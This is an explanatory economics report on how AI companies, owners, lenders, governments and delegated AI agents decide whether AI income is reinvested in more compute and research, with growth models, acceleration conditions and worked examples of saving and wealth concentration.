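# Who decides whether AI output is reinvested into more AI

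## What it means to reinvest AI output in more AI

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems sell the work those systems do and spend part of the income on better systems and the hardware to run more of them. Better systems then earn more, which pays for another round of investment. The speed of this feedback loop depends on technology and on decisions about money, because a company could instead pay the income to shareholders, save it or spend it on another line of business. Managers and the people who finance their companies make most of these decisions today, within limits that governments set, but they have started to hand some of them to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can place orders or move funds.

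*AI output* means the income, goods and research results that AI systems produce. Research counts even when nobody sells it. *The Work Now Within Reach*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in August 2026. People there still set the priorities and judged the results. *Compute* means computing power for AI: the chips, the data centres that house them and the hours they run.

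### How the loop turns

In an earlier account, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes the loop from the position of the company that pays for it. OpenAI buys compute, and its researchers use it to train stronger models. The models go into products, more people subscribe, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute and research. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw) to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concludes that even more compute would have brought in customers faster. The figures fit the idea that revenue drove compute about as well, since rising sales gave investors a reason to fund more data centres. In a loop, both effects happen at once, and the fact that compute and revenue grew together doesn't show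 how strong either effect is.

Income also pays for researchers and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI that helps to build its successors, describes one route in which higher output finances compute and another in which economic growth produces more training data. Output in the model can mean a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is clearly already under way within firms. A company can therefore run the loop for years before it has much effect on national statistics.

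To solve the model with these economic loops in it, Cunningham and colleagues assume that additions to compute and data rise in proportion to output, so 10 per cent more output brings 10 per cent more buying. Growth theorists often make this assumption, and it keeps the algebra manageable, but it also makes the fraction of output that goes back into AI a constant that nobody in the model decides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, treats the related loop between AI and AI research more cautiously. In that analysis, neither link in the loop is automatic, and human decisions can hold the process back, as can energy and hardware.

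### Progress on the same chips

An AI system can find a better algorithm that lets a company get more from the chips it already has, without buying anything. For example, GPT‑5.6 Sol helped OpenAI engineers rewrite the software that serves the company's models to customers in 2026. The change cut serving costs by 20 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

Such gains can sustain themselves only if doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the algorithms' quality, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can double the quality again. The loop through income instead requires somebody to pay for more chips first. Twice as many chips then let a company run twice as many copies of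 a model and also train a better one.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate the technological loop from the economic one in the same way, and find that growth depends on their combined strength. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research institute Forethought, gives the software loop roughly a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65 per cent, and greater chip production about 80 per cent. These are judgements backed by qualitative argument. If they are roughly right, the loops more likely to sustain acceleration are the ones that need buyers, and the reinvestment decision matters more than the picture of AI rewriting its own code would suggest.

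Even in the software loop, where no money changes hands, a company has to choose how to use its resources, because testing a new algorithm takes chip hours it could have sold.

### Four choices in one word

"Reinvestment" sounds like one decision. In practice a company makes four, and can stop the loop at any of them.

An AI company can keep its income or pay it out to its owners. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) titles the section on payouts "There Will Be No Dividends". Money paid to owners may still come back, because shareholders can use it to buy new shares and bonds. The model in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) depends on a similar process, in which AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of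 it, and their saving supports the high share prices that make rapid investment possible.

Income that stays in the company may go unspent. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Companies sometimes wait deliberately. Friar describes OpenAI committing capital in stages as demand appears, to avoid locking in more spending than sales justify.

A company that invests may put its money into something other than AI, such as warehouses or a business in an unrelated trade. The line between AI and other investment is not always clear. Building a power plant beside a data centre surely counts as investment in AI, but a new office for the sales team probably doesn't.

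Finally, compute can serve customers or go into building new models. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats what a model can produce as a function of the compute used to train it and the compute used to run it. Within limits, a developer can trade one for the other and keep the same performance. Serving customers earns money right away, while a training run earns nothing until the new model is on sale. Moving chips between these uses changes what the company gets for the same spending.

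### The reinvested share, with a worked example

The *reinvested share* is spending on more or better AI divided by the value of AI output over the same period. Suppose an AI company earns 100 in a year and spends 60 on running costs. It then borrows 50 and spends 90 on chips. Its reinvested share is 90/100, or 0.9. Only 40 of the 90 came from its own income, so without the loan the share could have been at most 0.4.

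Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps, which help in naming who had a say. Somebody initiates a proposal, somebody ratifies it, somebody carries it out, and somebody monitors the result. In large companies managers typically initiate and carry out, while a board of directors ratifies and monitors. Applied to the example, with the usual roles:

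| Step | Amount | Who chooses | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying running costs | 60 | Managers, within a budget | The board |
| Keeping the surplus | 40 | The board, by declaring no dividend | Owners, by electing other directors |
| Borrowing | 50 | Managers propose, the board ratifies | Lenders |
| Buying chips | 90 | Managers propose, the board ratifies | Lenders, if the loan has conditions; a government, if the sale needs a licence |
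| Dividing chip time between customers and new models | none | Managers, or an AI agent acting for them | The board, if it hears of it |

The general sum follows from the fact that money coming in must equal money going out:

reinvested share = (income + outside money − other costs − payouts − cash held back) / income

"Outside money" means loans and sales of new stock, and "other costs" means spending on anything except more or better AI. The share exceeds one when outside money is greater than the sum of other costs, payouts and held-back cash. In the example, the company would need to borrow more than 60. If it borrowed 80, it could spend 120 on chips, and the share would be 1.2.

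A company's share can also rise above 1 because of how analysts classify its costs. If 15 of the 60 in running costs went on researchers' pay and training runs, that 15 is spending on better AI too, and the share is 105/100, or 1.05, with the loan still at 50. Two analysts with the same accounts could honestly report 0.9 and 1.05. The denominator, revenue, is just as uncertain because it leaves out research results that the company uses itself and never prices.

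OpenAI says product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships support its growth, and only the revenue is output. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. That is more than eight years of revenue at the company's rate for the third quarter of 2026. Borrowing any amount lets a company reinvest sooner but gives lenders a claim on it. If the lenders in the example charge 10 per cent, the company owes them 5 next year before it can reinvest anything.

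*Reinvestment propensity* is a decision-maker's disposition to put the next unit of resources into more AI when that unit could do something else. The decision-maker can be a person, an institution or an AI agent. Propensity can differ widely from the share, which describes what happened to all the money. A manager eager to buy chips will show a low share if lenders refuse her or the factories have sold out. Friar notes that OpenAI must commit to compute years in advance, so a company in that position may keep recording a high share well after its managers have lost their enthusiasm.

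### Owning, deciding and blocking

A *decision right* is the recognised power to choose how a resource is used, and it may belong to someone other than the owner. The share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) almost entirely separate decision rights from economic ownership. A trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect a majority of the board but give it no claim on profits. The founders' company is to hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and also no claim on profits. Holders of Class N shares, mainly business partners, have the economic claim but ordinarily no vote.

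Someone can also have the right to decide without controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right formal authority and effective control real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior learns the answer, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because some projects are ruinous and the one he prefers is likely to be acceptable to her.

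Suppose a board has the formal right to decide on every investment plan, but the directors are informed about one plan in five and the managers about nine in ten. The directors then decide 20 per cent of cases on their own knowledge. The managers' preferred plan is approved in 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8 per cent nobody knows enough to act. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift control from superiors to subordinates, and an AI company ordering chips in a hurry is likely to face a lot of both.

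A veto is narrower than a decision right. The lenders in the example can refuse the 50 and so cut the chip purchase from 90 to 40, but they cannot make the company buy chips or choose what it does with the 40. But vetoes limit how fully anyone can give a decision away. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate, so formal authority stays at the top and delegation lasts only as long as the boss doesn't interfere. By that reasoning, a manager who lets an AI agent buy computing time can still take the decision back. Aghion and Tirole raise the question of whether she would notice a bad purchase in time to reverse it.

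### Who might be deciding

Five kinds of decision-maker could decide whether AI output is reinvested in more AI. Owners supply the capital and can usually replace the board. Managers draw up the spending plans and know most about them. Lenders decide how far spending can exceed income. Governments can tax, subsidise, license or forbid chip purchases and data centre construction. AI agents act under delegated authority, which means an owner or manager has given them the right to make a decision within stated limits.

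The agents, unlike lenders, raise the question of whether their disposition to reinvest matches what people want. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition in terms of the goals, values and behaviour that creators or operators intend. It adds that current research in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists do not yet know what goals today's systems have, if any.

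The word "people" also needs specifying. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that asking whether a system is aligned requires saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. If an operator tells an agent to put every spare dollar into chips and it obeys, the agent is aligned with the operator, even though the public may have preferred the money or the electricity to go elsewhere. If the operator had told it to hold cash, buying the same chips would make it misaligned with the operator. The propensity to reinvest therefore cannot by itself settle whether an agent is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that even a successfully aligned system may leave society unsafe.

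The five may also have little choice. Fama and Jensen assume that the organisations that survive are those that deliver what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs. If heavy reinvestment produces the best and cheapest AI, a board that votes for dividends will lose its customers to one that doesn't, and after a few years only the heavy reinvestors will be left, whatever their directors would have preferred. Anthropic has told investors something similar. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning getting AI to improve AI.

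A company raising money for compute has a strong incentive to call the spending unavoidable, so that claim is weak evidence that competition forces it to spend. Comparing companies would be a better test. If competition determines the share they reinvest, companies with very different owners and voting rules should reinvest similar shares, and a company that reinvests less should soon fall behind.

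## How the reinvested share affects growth

Suppose AI systems and the machines they run on produced everything, with no human labour. How fast the stock of AI capital grew would then depend on three numbers:

g = s·a − d

Here g is the yearly growth rate of the stock, s is the reinvested share, a is the value of what one unit of capital produces in a year, and d is the fraction of the stock that wears out or goes out of date each year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses this relation for an economy where machines can build more machines. There, a is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year.

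If a = 0.5 and d = 0.2, every 100 of capital produces 50 of output a year and loses 20. Owners who reinvest 40 per cent of output replace the 20 lost, so the capital stock stays constant. If they reinvest less, it shrinks. At 60 per cent it grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years, and at 90 per cent it grows by 25 per cent a year and doubles in about three.

If the company in the earlier example owns 200 of capital, its income of 100 and reinvested share of 0.9 make it grow by 25 per cent that year. Without the loan, its reinvested share could have been at most 0.4, and it would not have grown.

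Reinvesting a larger share of output speeds growth but at first leaves less for other uses. If 100 of capital produces 50 a year, reinvesting 60 per cent leaves 20 and reinvesting 90 per cent leaves 5. The amount left over at the 90 per cent share takes about eleven years to overtake the amount left over at 60 per cent. Whether owners choose the larger share depends on how patient they are.

The break-even share is d/a, so short-lived chips raise it. If the stock lost a third of its value each year, owners would have to reinvest 67 per cent of output to keep it from shrinking, and if it lost half, they would have to reinvest all of it. Obsolescence is a little less harmful than breakage, because chips usually become obsolete when newer ones do more for the same money, which raises a for the replacements.

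Better technology raises a too. If a doubles to 1 and owners still reinvest 60 per cent, growth rises from 10 to 40 per cent a year. To keep growth at 10 per cent, owners would have to cut the share to 30 per cent, and cut it again with every further improvement. Trammell and Korinek find that under standard assumptions about saving, owners would not cut it fast enough to keep growth from accelerating.

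### The condition for acceleration

AI companies also need algorithms, data and human researchers, which the formula leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues connect all of these through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent increase in the model's capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.8 per cent. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

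AI progress becomes self-sustaining when the combined strength of the loops exceeds one. It then keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. The threshold is one because of how discovery responds when algorithms improve by 1 per cent. If discovery also speeds up by 1 per cent, each year's progress keeps pace with the stock of past progress, and the growth rate stays constant. If discovery speeds up by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate rises. If it speeds up by less, growth slows unless somebody adds more researchers.

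Once AI earns money that pays for compute and data, three feedback loops matter. In the table, [x→y] is the percentage change in y when x rises by 1 per cent.

| Loop | How it runs | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Better algorithms make more capable models, which find better algorithms | [algorithms→capability] × [capability→discovery] / h |
| Training | More capable models raise output, which pays for training compute and data | [capability→output] × ([training compute→capability] + [data→capability]) |
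| Experiments | Better algorithms make more capable models, and the extra output pays for compute that researchers use | [algorithms→capability] × [capability→output] × [research compute→discovery] / h |

The divisor h is 1 − [algorithms→discovery]. It is large when new ideas get much harder to find as algorithms improve, which weakens both loops that depend on discovery. Research compute includes the chips for experiments and the chips that run AI researchers. Progress accelerates if

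research + training + experiments > 1

The sum applies when neither past discoveries nor the training loop is strong enough alone to sustain acceleration. If the training loop were strong enough alone, a company could accelerate without finding any new algorithms, by selling AI services and spending the proceeds on ever larger training runs.

### Where the reinvested share comes in

The reinvested share does not appear in this condition, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that additions to compute and data rise one-for-one with output.

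To put the decision back, let total output be Y and let spending on compute and data be sY. When output rises by 1 per cent, spending rises by 1 per cent plus whatever percentage change the decision-makers make to the share. In symbols, the elasticity of spending with respect to output is

m = 1 + d log s / d log Y

The training and experiments loops each pass through this purchase once, so m multiplies both of them:

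research + m × (training + experiments) > 1

If the share is constant, m equals 1 and the threshold is the same whether the company reinvests 10 per cent or 90. The higher share still brings the chips sooner, so it affects how fast everything happens. A share that changes as output grows moves the threshold itself. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the two economic loops have a combined strength of 0.3:

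| When output rises by 1 per cent | m | Total | Does progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share rises by 0.5 per cent | 1.5 | 1.05 | Yes |
| The share stays constant | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| The share falls by 0.5 per cent | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| Spending stays fixed in money, so the share falls by 1 per cent | 0 | 0.60 | No, and only the research loop is left |

A company can't raise its reinvested share forever. If it starts at 40 per cent and follows the top row of the table, it will be reinvesting all its output once output has grown about sixfold. After that, it needs outsiders to fund an ever larger part of its spending. A falling share has no such limit, so decision-makers can keep an AI system's progress below the threshold for much longer than they can keep it above.

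The claim that a constant share doesn't change the threshold also relies on a condition that ignores depreciation. If chips wear out, a company whose share is below d/a loses compute every year. Strong loops worsen the loss, because lower output pays for fewer chips and the models fall further behind. A constant share can therefore determine whether acceleration starts, even though it doesn't affect whether a company that is already growing speeds up.

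The reinvested share could rise or fall. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their budgets more from investors' expectations than from current revenue. A model that impresses investors could therefore raise spending by more than it raises sales, which would make m greater than one. Trammell and Korinek describe an opposing force, drawn from growth theories in which an innovator earns a profit only until somebody produces something better. If improvements arrived ever faster, the time for earning that profit would shrink towards zero, and investors would stop funding new ones. Growth in those theories therefore stays bounded, even where the technology would permit an explosion.

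### How close the loops are to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the research loop. Leaving out the economic loops simplifies the estimate, and they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many AI benchmarks. In their estimates, the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it. Progress has therefore grown in proportion to effort, which gives a return to research of about 1. They also estimate that algorithms 10 per cent more efficient raise the index by about 0.6 points, which corresponds to a coefficient of 6.5 in their formula. The strength of the research loop is then

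1 × 6.5 × (the gain in research productivity from one more index point)

and it exceeds one if a point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. For a sense of scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

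The 9 per cent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the true gain is smaller. But the 9 per cent is also an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did, so the latest index points may well add more than the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

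A gain of 9 per cent gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. In their model, extra training compute and better algorithms raise capability equally well. With a constant reinvested share, the training loop could therefore supply the 0.4 alone if one index point raised output by about 6 per cent. If the share fell by half a per cent for every 1 per cent of extra output, one index point would have to raise output by about 12 per cent.

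A national economy seems far from even 6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to add 1.4 per cent to productivity over the next three. Revenue at the leading AI developers, by contrast, has been growing about threefold a year. Not all of that growth came from better models, since some came from new customers and from having more chips to serve them. Still, the loop could plausibly reach the required strength inside an AI company before it does in a national economy.

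The research loop may also depend on buying chips more than the calibration implies. Some recent algorithmic advances deliver most of their benefit to very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only a company with enough compute to exploit it. In that case, if the company stopped buying chips, its models would stop improving even if its AI researchers kept having good ideas.

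### Combining loops that are too weak alone

Davidson and colleagues provide the general method behind the three-loop condition. For each pair of things that accumulate, such as better software, better hardware and a larger stock of chips, they ask how much 1 per cent more of one speeds up the accumulation of the other. The answers form a matrix, and progress accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself, exceeds one.

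If software and hardware each feed back on themselves with a strength of 0.7, neither can accelerate alone, because that requires a strength above 1. But if a 1 per cent improvement in either also speeds up progress in the other by 0.4 per cent, the combined system has a largest eigenvalue of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and both accelerate. An estimate for any one loop can therefore be below 1 while the system as a whole accelerates.

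Trammell and Korinek report that, across the economy, estimates put the return to research at about a third of the level at which automated research would accelerate on its own. The requirement is lower if output is also reinvested in capital. With the original level set to 1, the return then has to exceed the share of income that does not go to capital. Capital now earns about a third of income, so the requirement is about two-thirds, and the estimated return of one-third is too low. The same return would be enough if automation raised capital's share of income above two-thirds. This calculation again assumes that the reinvested share is constant.

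### What an ideal planner would spend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) derives the reinvested share rather than assuming it. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates a world economy in which investment buys compute, compute automates jobs, and automation raises output. An imaginary planner chooses how much the world saves and how to divide investment among chips and data centres, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital. The planner aims to maximise a representative person's consumption over time, with future consumption discounted.

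Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion plan for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that, so bringing automation forward is worth a very large upfront cost. AI output in 2025 was tiny compared with $25 trillion, so the planner's reinvested share would have been far above one.

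In Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the planner moves resources from conventional capital to chip factories and data centres well before these add much to output. Growth during automation is then 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 per cent a year. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were incredulous at the default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027.

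Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. This is reasonable for a first model, but it leaves out most of the decisions this report is about. In the model, the people who give up consumption to pay for chips also gain from automation, so nobody has to persuade a lender, and workers who lose their wages share in the returns. The planner also counts every benefit from a new algorithm, including benefits to rivals who copy it, while a company would count only its own. An optional setting makes the planner ignore some of these wider benefits and invest less.

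The planner in the basic version also knows exactly how much compute automation will take, and the model assumes that enough compute and innovation can eventually automate any task. Epoch AI expects uncertainty about this to reduce investment and offers another setting that accounts for it. The $25 trillion is best read as an estimate of what automation would be worth to a world that could act as one investor and was sure of the result, which makes it poor evidence of what companies will spend.

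Market structure can change the result considerably. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares competing AI producers with a monopoly. The monopoly raises prices, makes less AI and slows AI's spread through the economy, because restricting supply is more profitable.

### AI as an input to AI

Jackson and Kanik also consider a more literal kind of reinvestment. In their main model, workers build AI, which competes with some of them for jobs in other industries. In an extension, the AI sector can use part of its own output in place of the workers whom AI can replace.

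For a long stretch, the amount of AI that the AI sector keeps doesn't affect wages, prices or total output. As long as other industries employ replaceable workers alongside AI, a unit of AI costs the same as a worker who does the same job. If the AI sector keeps one more unit, it can release a worker to do the job that unit would have done in another industry, so total output stays the same.

The reinvested share starts to affect growth when other industries have no replaceable workers left. In the main model, AI's share of total spending then stops rising, and each further 1 per cent gain in AI productivity adds a fixed percentage to output. In the extension, the AI sector goes on replacing its own workers, and each productivity gain adds more to output than the last. The pay gap between workers who are essential to building AI and workers whom AI replaces also widens without limit. In Jackson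 and Kanik's worked example, other industries start using AI when its productivity reaches 2 on the model's scale, and the two versions give identical results until productivity reaches about 3.5.

Productivity here rises for reasons outside the model, and the AI that the sector keeps does not accumulate, so the model cannot show the compounding in g = s·a − d. But it does show that reinvestment achieves nothing when AI merely takes over work that a person would have done at the same price.

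### When more money buys more compute

The reinvested share matters less if chips, electricity or human work limit growth however much is spent. This objection is partly right, and its strength depends on who is buying and how quickly supply can respond.

For a small buyer, more money buys proportionally more compute. *GATE* uses a price of about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so ten cost roughly $300,000. Thousands of chips working together also need cooling, power equipment and fast connections. At the scale of the world economy, the cost of each extra unit of compute rises steeply because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand quickly.

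When buyers as a group spend more, the extra money is divided between more chips and higher prices. Suppose a 1 per cent higher price brings σ per cent more chips onto the market. Each additional 1 per cent of spending then buys σ/(1 + σ) per cent more chips, and the rest goes to higher prices. If factories are already at full capacity, σ is zero and all the extra spending goes to chip makers through higher prices. If σ is 1, half the increase buys chips, and if σ is 3, three-quarters does.

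This fraction multiplies the compute part of the training and experiments loops, just as m does. If economic loops have a strength of 0.3 and run entirely through compute, a σ of 1 reduces that strength to 0.15 even when the reinvested share stays constant. To offset that, buyers would have to raise the share by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent of extra output.

A single company can still gain from higher spending when the industry as a whole cannot. If the chip factories have sold out, a company that offers more gets chips that a rival would otherwise have bought, which speeds up its own loop and slows the rival's. In the short run, then, each company's reinvested share helps determine which companies grow, while factory capacity determines how much compute is available in total.

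Computing capacity can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest. Much of the increase probably came from orders placed long before, so it is better evidence of what sustained spending can achieve than of what an extra billion dollars would buy today. The figures also cover only one supplier.

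Money has less effect where the obstacle is permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A company with more cash can bid for the sites that remain, but bidding more does not increase the number of approved sites.

Natural resources seem unlikely to stop growth soon. Trammell and Korinek point out that these resources account for less than 5 per cent of the value of production, and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. But a fixed resource limits what reinvestment can do even if it earns only a small share of income. If land and similar resources earn 5 per cent of income and machines do all the work, the economy eventually grows 20 times as fast as its technology improves, whatever constant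 share of output its owners reinvest. Reinvesting a higher share makes the economy larger but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

The effect of a higher reinvested share on growth can take decades to fade. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and a fifth of the capital stock wears out each year, a small rise in the share still has about half of its initial effect on growth 35 years later. A board or government deciding how much to reinvest today can therefore treat that effect as real.

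Tasks that only people can do are a tighter constraint. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model involves two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them. If the two start out using equal amounts of compute, making one ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45 per cent, and making it infinitely efficient cuts it by only 50 per cent. After the early gains, further spending on the process that AI can improve saves almost no more compute, and the company would do better to hire people for the other process or build an AI system that can take it over.

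## How much the owners of AI save

The reinvested share is an average over everyone who receives AI income, and people save very different fractions of what they receive. Suppose AI systems earn $100. If half goes to people who save 10 per cent and half to people who save 50 per cent, together they save $30. If four-fifths went to the high savers instead, they would together save $42 at the same individual saving rates.

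Worldwide, saving limits reinvestment, because every loan to an AI company is somebody's saving. Savings don't have to go into AI, since savers can also buy government bonds or second homes. Managers often make that choice for the owners, as "Who controls AI spending inside companies" describes. A company that keeps its profits is saving on its shareholders' behalf, and shareholders who would rather spend the money have to sell shares or borrow. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its earnings as dividends but prefers it to build more data centres.

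Ownership of these companies is concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of household-owned public stock in 2023, the next 9 per cent held 39 per cent, and the poorest half held 1 per cent. Private companies, including many AI start-ups, have even fewer owners. If AI moves income from wages to profits, total saving will depend largely on how much of that income this small group saves.

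### The Cambridge relation

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists at Cambridge in England worked out how growth depends on what capital owners save. Luigi Pasinetti's version, from 1962, has capitalists who live entirely on profits and workers who save part of their income and so own some capital too. On a path of steady growth,

growth rate = capitalists' saving rate × rate of return

If capital earns 10 per cent a year after depreciation and capitalists save half of that, their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. In steady growth everything grows at the same rate, so the economy also grows by 5 per cent. If workers save more, they come to own more of the capital, but they don't change the growth rate or the return on capital.

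The relation assumes that both groups earn the same return, that each saves a fixed fraction of its income, and that workers save too little to finance all investment.

Pasinetti assumed that population and technology determine growth, and used the relation to find the return. If growth is 5 per cent and capitalists save half their income, the return has to be 10 per cent, and if they save more, it falls. In an economy where machines build machines, technology fixes the return instead, and the capitalists' saving rate determines growth. In the earlier example, owners who reinvested 60 per cent of output earned 30 a year after depreciation on 100 of capital, and added 10 to their stock. They therefore saved one-third of their net income. Multiplying that by the 30 per cent return gives growth of 10 per cent, the same as g = s·a − d.

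### Why the most patient end up with the capital

Capitalists also differ in how much they save. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people discount the future less than others, the more patient people would eventually own everything and everyone else would live at subsistence. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved a version of this for households that earn wages but cannot borrow against them.

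In that economy, a household adds to its wealth when the return on capital is above its discount rate and draws its wealth down when the return is below it. The return falls as capital accumulates. Suppose one household discounts the future at 3 per cent a year and another at 5 per cent. At a return of 4 per cent, the patient household saves while the impatient one spends its wealth. The return can settle only at 3 per cent, because the patient household would keep adding capital at any higher return. By then the impatient household has sold all its capital and lives on its wages. Discount rates of 3.0 and 3.1 per cent would lead to the same outcome, but much more slowly.

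If the return stays constant, wealth never settles. Takashi Hayashi describes how households then generally divide into those whose wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence and those whose wealth grows without limit. Even within the growing group, small differences in saving compound. Suppose A and B each start with 100 and earn 10 per cent a year. A saves 90 per cent of the income and B saves 50 per cent, so A's wealth grows by 9 per cent a year and B's by 5 per cent:

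| Year | A's wealth | B's wealth | Ratio | Joint saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 70% |
| 50 | 7,436 | 1,147 | 6.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 552,904 | 13,150 | 42 | 89% |

Higher returns widen the gap faster. If both owners earned 30 per cent a year and kept their saving rates, A would be about 143 times as rich as B after 50 years.

The joint saving rate rises because more of the income goes to A. If all the savings went into AI, the reinvested share would therefore rise as output grew, and the multiplier m from the acceleration condition would be greater than one. But the effect is small. Over the first 50 years, the pair's income grows about 43-fold while their saving rate rises by only a fifth, so m averages about 1.05. As A comes to own nearly everything, m falls back to one.

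### What slows the concentration

A flat tax on capital income slows the growth of A's wealth but doesn't let B catch up. If a government takes half of what each earns and each still saves the same fraction of the rest, A's wealth grows by 4.5 per cent a year and B's by 2.5 per cent, and after 50 years A is still 2.6 times as rich as B. To keep their wealth equal, the government would instead have to take a little under 4 per cent of A's wealth every year and none of B's.

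B could also keep up by earning a higher return, but she would need 18 per cent against A's 10. In practice, higher returns usually go to the rich. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's evidence that the largest American university endowments earned the best returns between 1980 and 2010, because big funds can hire better managers and buy more kinds of investment. They add that private firms, which small savers mostly can't invest in, hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

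Large losses can undo decades of saving. A war or a failed investment that cost A 85 per cent of her wealth in year 50 would bring her back level with B. Heirs can do the same more slowly. If A's children spent enough to shrink the fortune by 5 per cent a year, B would overtake them in about 19 years.

Population growth can also affect who owns the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, extend the Ramsey–Becker economy to a growing population whose new members start with no wealth. In some of the equilibria they find, less patient people keep part of the capital permanently.

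### Saving well and investing well

A and B earn a guaranteed 10 per cent, but an investor in AI could well lose money. Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) that, among investors who save the same fraction, wealth goes over many rounds of gains and losses to those who maximise the expected growth of the logarithm of their wealth, a strategy gamblers call the Kelly rule.

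An investment that is equally likely to double or lose 60 per cent each year gains 20 per cent a year on average. Yet an investor who starts with 100 and puts in everything each year has only 80 after one good year and one bad one. Another who starts with the same amount but invests a third of her money each year, keeping the rest in cash, has about 107. Over many years, the cautious investor almost certainly ends up with nearly all of their combined wealth.

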